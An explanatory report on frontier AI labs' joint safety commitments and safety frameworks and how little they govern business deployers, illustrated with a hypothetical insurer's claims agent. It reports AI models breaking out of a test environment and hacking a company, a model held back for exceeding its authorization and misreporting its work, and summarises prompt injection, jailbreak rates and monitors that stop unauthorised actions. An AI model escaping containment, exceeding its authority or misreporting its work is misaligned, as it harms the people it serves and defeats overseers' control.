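# Shared AI safety standards among frontier labs and what they can and cannot govern in business deployments

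## Who builds, who deploys, and what counts as a standard?

Shared AI safety standards are rules, tests and practices that several frontier labs have accepted, whether or not anything enforces them. A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The best-known recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary one-page document that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described the talks about it while they were at an early stage.

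Most organisations that run these labs' models are deployers, meaning they use an AI system in their own work or offer it to customers or staff. How far the labs' standards protect a deployer depends on what each company between the lab and the customer controls, and on what kind of rule each "standard" is.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, in which nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function. The survey also asked about agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent of respondents said they were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22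 per cent. Respondents were describing their own employers, and "scaling" in a single function may involve little use, so the figures are better evidence of a trend than of exact levels of adoption.

Some large deployers have started to organise. On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. In an open letter quoted in *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy* (Mills, 2026), they complain that corporate America has "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy.

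### From the lab to the claimant

A hypothetical insurer builds an agent that reads a claim form and the attached photographs, looks up the customer's policy, drafts a decision and in some cases orders the payment. The agent's model comes from a frontier lab, and the insurer rents it through a cloud provider.

The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) from EIOPA, the European insurance supervisor, covered 347 firms in 25 countries. It found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. Customer-facing uses made up 36 per cent of the total, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Most of the insurers buy finished tools or build on another company's pre-trained model, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption*.

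The lab trains the model and adds safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, or restricted access. It can alter the model for every customer at once. How much it can see of the insurer's use depends on how the insurer accesses the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, rents out models from many labs through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each model into accounts that its own staff run. The labs can't access those accounts, so they can't see customers' prompts or the model's replies, including any claims the insurer submits for assessment.

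The cloud host can see more, within limits that the customer partly sets. According to AWS's *Data retention* documentation, a customer can forbid AWS from keeping any prompts or outputs, but then cannot use some models. To use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, the customer must let AWS store the traffic for up to 30 days and have its staff review it where necessary. AWS does not pass this traffic to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 has no such condition. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page.

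These terms can change quickly. When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* attacked this condition as the end of the service's neutrality. By late November, AWS had replaced the arrangement with review by its own staff. An insurer that had documented its data flows in June would have had to document them again.

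Even a host that stores everything checks for particular problems. AWS monitors for breaches of its own terms or the lab's. If the agent refuses a valid claim because it misread an exclusion clause, the refusal would not normally breach either set of terms, so there is no reason to expect the host to notice it.

An integrator is a company that builds a product on a lab's model and sells it to deployers. The invented insurer builds its own agent, so it does the integrator's work itself. If it had bought a finished claims product, a software vendor would have chosen the agent's tools and written its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user input. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt but can see only the one it wrote. Two companies can therefore give the same model conflicting instructions without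 either knowing.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the most detailed account of who does what when a company builds on a rented model. Under this framework, the host of a managed cloud platform supplies the computing, the catalogue of models, the gateways and some basic guardrails. The customer designs the application and its safety systems, secures its connections to other software, governs the data and evaluates the model it chooses. Microsoft also tells its customers that the split of responsibility for AI risks between them and Microsoft depends on the type of deployment.

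As deployer, the insurer also decides which claims the agent may settle, which records it may open and who can stop it. The insurer sees the consequences best, because it holds the claim files and receives the complaints, but it can see little of how the lab made the model. It can change supplier, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how applications built around one model's peculiarities become costly to move, although large enterprise customers have some influence over model providers and cloud hosts.

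The claimant sees a letter and perhaps a payment. She can do little more than supply facts and dispute the decision with the insurer. CoSAI's framework has eight roles, including the users of an AI system, but no role for a person the system is used to assess who never uses it herself.

These names describe roles, and one company often has several. Google, for instance, trains models, runs a cloud that rents out models and sells finished AI products. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found that organisations frequently occupy more than one position. It used software to extract relationships among about 9,700 organisations from public documents, so private deals are missing, and the count falls to about 4,500 without the organisations that appear only once or twice. A company's role also affects its legal duties. Under the EU AI Act, a downstream company that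 substantially modifies a high-risk AI system counts as its provider and takes on a provider's duties (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

Each party can generally see and control only the components it manages, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) observes, and this narrow view is itself a source of risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why warnings are not passed down the supply chain. Suppliers probably withhold what they know for commercial reasons, a supplier may not realise it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when the components are combined, so they may not appear until the system is in use.

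In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them. This weakness does little damage if the model only summarises documents, but the insurer's agent reads documents from strangers and can also open a customer database, so an attack can leak personal data. CoSAI analyses a similar leak from a customer-service chatbot and identifies four accountable parties. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness and for documenting it, and the cloud platform is responsible for the isolation that should contain the damage. The application developer should have checked inputs and limited access, and the deploying organisation should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot could reach. Our insurer would be both the application developer and the deploying organisation. CoSAI's division of responsibility is only a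 proposal, and a court need not follow it.

### Five kinds of rule

People use the word "standard" for rules that work in quite different ways. The differences show most clearly in what happens after a breach.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company's own staff and management | Whatever the company decides, plus criticism if outsiders find out |
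| Joint commitment | Several companies, sometimes with a government | The signatories, as a matter of honour | Loss of reputation |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Nobody, until an organisation adopts it or a contract or law requires it | Refusal or loss of a certificate, where one exists |
| Contract | The parties, though the supplier often drafts it | The parties | Suspension, termination or a claim for money |
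| Law | Legislatures and regulators | Everyone within its scope | Fines, court orders or damages |

The most important company policy here is a lab's safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and describes what the lab does when it finds them. The lab writes this framework itself and can change it. Deployers also have policies. Nearly half of the insurers in EIOPA's survey had a dedicated AI policy, almost double the share in 2023, according to GRC Report.

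The Accord is a joint commitment. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the outcome as a self-regulatory framework. "Morally binding" is a fair label, since there is no penalty for breaking the commitment.

Technical standards are more exact than a promise to be responsible, so a third party can check whether an organisation meets them. This check is called conformity assessment. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how an organisation should run a management system for AI. SAFA would fit two rows of the table, because competitors would found it by agreement and it would then run tests.

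Some of the labs' rules bind the insurer through contracts. A lab's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models, and on Bedrock the cloud host, AWS, enforces it. AWS makes customers responsible for what they and their users put into the service and for the content they generate with it. It may suspend a customer that breaks the applicable terms or fails to answer its questions. Of the rules that apply to the insurer, these have the most immediate consequences, and they mainly regulate the insurer's own conduct.

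Laws specifically for frontier labs are recent. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls California's S.B. 53 the first American law to regulate frontier developers. The insurer, by contrast, was subject to insurance, privacy and discrimination law long before it bought any AI.

The table's rows overlap, because a voluntary statement can acquire legal force once a company makes it in public. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging among other things that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500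 per proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has yet ruled on the claims, so the case shows only that a prosecutor thinks a lab's own safety promises can support a lawsuit.

### Severe risks and ordinary harms

The labs' commitments mainly address severe risks: help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattack, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they fail to stop it in time. Signatories to the Accord are asked to monitor their models in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

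The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI itself has called the episode a "warning shot".

A deployer's daily worries look different. Tinkoff and colleagues asked companies about risks including inaccuracy, privacy breaches, unfairness, regulatory compliance and decisions that nobody can explain. CoSAI cites an airline whose chatbot misstated its policy on bereavement fares; a Canadian court held the airline responsible, and it paid the customer $812.02. The insurer's agent could refuse a valid claim, send one customer's medical report to another, treat claimants from certain districts worse than the rest, or be down on the morning after a storm. These harms are ordinary but not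 always small, since an agent that discriminates may do so in every claim it handles.

Labs have good reason to concentrate on severe risks. A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen depends largely on the model and its safeguards, so one careful test by the lab is informative for every customer. But the lab cannot test whether the same model will treat an insurer's claimants fairly, because that depends on the insurer's policies, data, prompts and human reviewers, none of which the lab has. It also cannot monitor the results on Bedrock.

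The two groups overlap. The Accord also calls for controls to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended", which, read broadly, covers a wrongly refused claim, although the areas it then names are all severe ones. McKinsey's list of business risks also includes "unauthorized or unintended action". An agent that pays a claim it had no authority to pay and one that breaks out of a test environment both exceed their authority, so training that keeps a model within its authority would probably reduce both problems.

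## What have the frontier labs agreed to in common?

Frontier labs have made joint safety commitments since July 2023, usually at a government's invitation. Nearly all of these commitments put little more than the labs' reputations at stake. The exception is the European Union's code of practice, which is backed by a statute. The signatories also differ from one commitment to the next. Meta, for instance, signed the White House Accord but refused the European code and rejects the thinking behind SAFA. A business that wants to rely on a shared standard therefore has to check whether its supplier accepted it.

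### Promises made before 2025

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) covers security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies also promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The reports were to include effects on fairness and bias, and the companies would also research discrimination and privacy. These last topics made the 2023 text more relevant to an insurer's daily concerns than the Accord was three years later.

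The 2023 promises did not provide for an inspector or a penalty for breaking them. The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulation covered the same issues, so they probably still formally stand, although the administration that obtained them left office in January 2025.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members use the non-profit to support safety research, document common practices and warn one another of threats. It cannot order a member to do anything. Its main practical value is probably the exchange of warnings, since a lab that discovers a new way around its safeguards can tell its rivals before attackers use it against them.

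Sixteen companies, including Samsung, the French lab Mistral AI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, accepted the Seoul commitments in May 2024 at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that would define the level of severe risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. This is the strongest promise in any of the joint commitments, but each company sets its own level, and the commitments are voluntary.

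### The European code of practice

The EU AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a lab that declines must comply with the Act anyway and show by other means that it does. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

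The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework and assesses each model for four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept, secures the model against theft, and reports on the model and any serious incident to the Commission's AI Office. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

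Very little in that chapter concerns business customers. The relevant clause is in the code's separate transparency chapter, which commits a lab to informing companies that build its model into their own systems about the model's capabilities and limitations. In Europe, the hypothetical insurer would be one of those companies. The Act contains the same duty, so xAI and Meta must provide this information whether or not they signed the transparency chapter.

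### Washington's unpublished review framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to devise a way for the government to examine the most capable models before their release. On 4 August the White House presented a voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other AI companies, and those present agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so its contents are known only through reporting such as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on a person familiar with the briefing.

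The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, though Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. A developer may hand over such a model, in nearly final form, for up to 30 days before release. Various administration officials would review it, and the lab's own employees would have only limited access in the meantime. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and the benchmarks behind that decision may be classified.

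Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid the review, but some people in the industry fear that customers will come to prefer closed models as "government-approved". The framework could therefore influence what businesses buy, even though it doesn't mention businesses. Buyers could not judge what the approval was worth, because the thresholds are secret. The list of "trusted partners" that receive the most powerful models early is also secret, and a large deployer might be on it or might be competing with a company that is.

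The secrecy has drawn criticism from people who otherwise disagree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, suspects the framework is too weak and argued that a rulebook known only to the tech companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, fears a burdensome "de facto licensing regime". Outsiders cannot assess either concern while the text stays private.

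### The White House Accord

The Accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", came eight weeks after that meeting, and this time the White House published the text. President Trump signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee.

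Suppose a lab runs a filter meant to stop its model from helping anyone make a pathogen. The filter is one of the lab's internal controls. An internal team checks that it catches what it should and that engineers repair any gaps. An external auditor or evaluator separately assesses whether the filter and the monitoring around it work as intended. All of them report to an independent committee of the board of directors, which must make sure the repairs happen.

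Banks and public companies already manage many of their risks this way, as the National Law Review points out. It finds the outside audit the most interesting part, but that is also the part with the most gaps. The Accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, what the tests should involve, or what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The company selects and pays its auditor and need not publish the results. It could therefore keep every promise in the Accord with a superficial audit, and its customers might never know.

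The internal controls are supposed to operate during deployment as well as training, but "deployment" here means the lab's own release and operation of a model. On a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, the lab cannot see customers' traffic. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. So if the insurer rents its model through Bedrock, Amazon is the company best placed to monitor that model in use, but it has promised nothing under the Accord. A lab could still require monitoring in its contract with the host. Google is in a different position because it signed the Accord and also runs its own cloud.

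The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they accepted that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal. No federal agency currently supervises compliance. The closest thing to a supervisor is the White House's AI task force. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

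On 3 December 2026 members of the task force met the companies and settled some dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement. (The statement names SpaceX where the Accord had xAI; Elon Musk runs both.)

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls into effect |
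| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet and review compliance with the Accord |

It is a little odd that the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due, since an auditor needs something to audit against. There may be a good reason, since auditors need time to learn a lab's systems and could comment on the draft standards. Still, a lab's announcement in January that it has an auditor will not show that an audit has taken place. The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate minimum for each, and the word "internal" suggests the latter.

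### The planned standards authority

SAFA is the labs' plan for standards that would be the same for every member. It goes back to a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wrote that most of the money would have to come from the industry because the body would need top technical staff and a great deal of computing power. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

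Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison makes SAFA look somewhat stronger than it is, because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, also supervises FINRA.

The labs also wanted federal oversight of their standards body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in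 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December, so SAFA is best treated as a plan.

The most detailed English-language accounts of the plan are short. A fuller one is 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's reporting for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. On this account SAFA would:

- support tests by third parties before a model's release;
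- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The third may matter more than it seems, because much of what the labs have promised since 2023 is too vague to check. A common definition of adequate external testing, for example, would let outsiders compare one lab with another.

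The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The US Commerce Department already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to examine increasingly complex models and want to add tests to its programme, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. The membership rules were also undecided, and Stan notes that the plan's enforcement powers "have not been set out". Until enforcement is decided, it is hard to say whether SAFA would differ much from the Frontier Model Forum, which three of the same companies helped to found. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that founding another body would not necessarily solve anything, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create such bodies to be seen responding to public worry.

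Meta is not taking part. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and says each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian lab Cohere objects that the dominant labs would be writing rules for their competitors. The working group expects to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first round of assessments, though a developer could be included later if one of its models reached SAFA's capability threshold.

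Zuckerberg and Huang nevertheless signed the Accord a few days after The Information's report, and Zuckerberg publicly welcomed it. Their positions are consistent because the Accord lets each company run its own controls and choose its own auditor, whereas SAFA would write common tests and decide who may audit.

SAFA's certificates could fill the Accord's largest gap, which is that it sets no qualifications for auditors. But the six signatories are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, quite possibly before SAFA exists, and Meta would not have to choose one certified by SAFA. For some time at least, two labs may both truthfully claim to have an independent auditor but mean different things by it.

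### Paris and Dumfries House

Two European initiatives followed within weeks of the Accord. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting on AI security with governments and technology companies, and the French presidency announced that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed a common text. According to Libnanews (2026), developers agree to share information about known risks and to provide a way to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions.

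The directory is the most promising item here for a buyer, who could use it to compare suppliers in one place. But the evaluations concern severe risks, so it would not help with the insurer's ordinary ones. The commitment on interruption could affect a deployer more directly. If a lab stops a model that has become dangerous, every agent that runs on the model stops too. The reported terms leave open who would make that decision and how much warning a customer would get.

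The Dumfries House Principles appeared on 4 December and are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had gathered AI leaders in September. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch at Buckingham Palace, though attendance is weaker evidence of commitment than a signature. The principles are a statement of values, and IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) notes that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. But they contain the plainest sentence about deployers in any of these texts, which The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

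An insurer could read "proportionate" in that sentence to mean that the lab should bear most of the blame for a faulty model, while the lab could read it to mean that the insurer should, for letting the model decide claims. The principles provide no one to settle the disagreement, so the sentence gives neither side a claim against the other.

### Clauses that reach a deployer

The Accord applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models". A business that rents a finished model seems to fall outside it, because the business deploys the model in the ordinary sense but does not train it. In the Accord's opening lines, the signatories accept responsibility for developing their technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". That is a statement of purpose, and none of the four layers requires them to tell customers anything.

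The 2023 and Seoul commitments both include a promise to publish reports on a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Deployers can read these reports, but the promise is to the public at large, and a deployer has no special standing to ask about something a report leaves out. The table below therefore counts such promises as indirect. It counts a duty as owed to deployers only where a clause singles out business customers or companies that build on a model.

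| Undertaking | Duty towards a deployer? | Duty on a deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Indirect: public reports on limitations and appropriate uses | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | No | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Indirect: public reports and a published safety framework | No |
| EU code, safety and security chapter, 2025 | Slight: channels for downstream companies and users to report serious incidents | No |
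| EU code, transparency chapter, 2025 | Yes, if the deployer builds its own system on the model: information on capabilities and limitations | No |
| US review framework, August 2026 | Unknown, because the text is secret | Unknown |
| The Accord, September 2026 | No: customers appear only in the statement of purpose | No |
| Accord milestones, December 2026 | None reported | None reported |
| SAFA (planned) | None reported | None reported |
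| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Possibly: information about known risks, but the reports do not name the recipients | None reported |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Only as a principle: developers share responsibility for foreseeable harms | Only as a principle: deployers share it too |

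## What protection does a business inherit from the lab?

The joint commitments give deployers almost no rights, but a business that rents a frontier model still gets some protection from the lab. The lab's safeguards against severe risks usually come with the model, and the lab may decide not to sell a dangerous model. This protection works best against deliberate misuse, such as an attempt to build a cyberweapon. It becomes less certain as the business adds its own instructions, documents, tools and training, because the lab never tested that combination.

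### From a dangerous capability to a release

For each dangerous capability in its safety framework, a lab sets a threshold, tests new models against it and adds safeguards when a model reaches it. The lab then decides whether to release, restrict or withhold the model.

OpenAI took its model GPT-6 Astra through all of these steps in August and September 2026. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels, High and Critical. The full *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, the company needs such safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the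 reason for this rule, since a model that can break into well-defended systems is already dangerous inside the lab.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI placed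 Astra at the Critical level, the first of its models to reach it.

OpenAI had meanwhile paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and strengthened the safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the refusals, so OpenAI doesn't rely on them alone. It uses separate classifiers to check for cyber misuse and sets stricter limits on accounts that seem risky. Other monitors read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop anything that looks unauthorised.

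The word "sufficiently" is the weak point in this sequence. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends which safeguards are enough, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision. A customer can read what the company concluded but has no say in how much remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

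### Three definitions of a dangerous cyber capability

Frameworks from different labs look alike in outline, but their thresholds measure different things. Cyberattack is a good risk to compare them on because it affected releases more than any other risk in 2026.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it has either of two capabilities. The first is finding unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help. The second is inventing a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carrying it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

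An outsider can test for something close to the second condition, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, has done so. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and gave each model only a goal. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

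AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No human defenders watched the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was right to treat the capability as real, but weaker evidence about what would happen to an actual company. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the public versions have safeguards the tested ones lacked, so the result also indicates how much protection now depends on those safeguards.

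Google DeepMind defines its threshold by expected harm. Under the September 2025 wording, a model reaches the critical level for cyber when it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company therefore has to estimate who would use the model, what they could already do without it and how much damage would follow, so two careful people could disagree about the same test scores. In April 2026, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* and added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches any threshold, so a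 model below the threshold may still have some protection.

Anthropic's policy is the hardest to compare. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how early versions defined capability levels, attached safeguards to each and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. Those versions had no fixed threshold for cyberattack, which the 2025 text listed as a capability to investigate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, gives a central place to Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risks, and includes a procedure for outside reviewers. These reports can explain more than a threshold can, but readers have to follow the argument to learn whether a model is dangerous, rather than check whether it crosses a set threshold.

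The same model could thus be rated Critical under OpenAI's policy, fall below the critical level in Google DeepMind's and be discussed at length under Anthropic's. If a supplier tells the insurer that its model "did not reach a critical threshold", the insurer learns little until it knows which lab's threshold the supplier means and which version of the policy it comes from. Anthropic had already reached version 3.3 of its policy by 26 May, three months after version 3.0.

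### What arrives with the model

When OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, it blocked the model's most dangerous functions for most customers. These customers could use Astra for defensive work such as secure code review but not for creating attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name them, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue.

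Anthropic makes a similar division between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is the version an ordinary business can rent. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers.

A buyer therefore has to check which configuration a published result describes. For example, OpenAI's charts of Astra's hacking skill show the model with Daybreak Blue access, which most customers don't have. The insurer should not expect the Astra it rents to find flaws in its network as well as those charts suggest. It also should not assume that a safety result for Fable applies to Mythos, or the reverse, just because they share an underlying model.

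The insurer benefits from the cyber restrictions mostly as a potential victim. Its claims agent has no need to attack anything, but criminals would like to enter its network, and the insurer is safer if they can't use Astra to do it. It would get this benefit even if it had never bought a model from OpenAI. The benefit is partial because criminals may use another model or get round the safeguards. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to reassess their own defences.

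Training and monitoring that keep a model within its authority are closer to the insurer's concerns. OpenAI says Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect explicit restrictions. OpenAI also runs monitors that stop actions that look unauthorised. If the claims agent tried to open records it had no permission to see, such a monitor might catch it.

These monitors also make mistakes. OpenAI warned that they may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user may be able to review the action and continue. When a business reaches the model through the API, the interface software uses to call it, the task stops. An insurer whose agent works this way could be left with a half-processed claim, with the photographs assessed but no letter sent. It would need a way to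 detect that the task had stopped and a person to finish it.

Monitoring also protects a customer only where somebody runs it. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors its frontier models across "most" internal and external deployment settings, which leaves some out. A cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock may also run different checks from the lab's own service, so two insurers could rent the same model from different sellers and get different protection.

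### The release that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra but announced in late September that it was holding the model back. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a lab protecting ordinary customers by withholding a product. Neither fault is a dangerous capability of the kind that frameworks list, but both would matter in a claims department, where an agent might approve a payment that only a manager may approve, or report that it had checked a policy when it hadn't. OpenAI could see the problem across many tests, whereas a single customer might have taken months to recognise a pattern.

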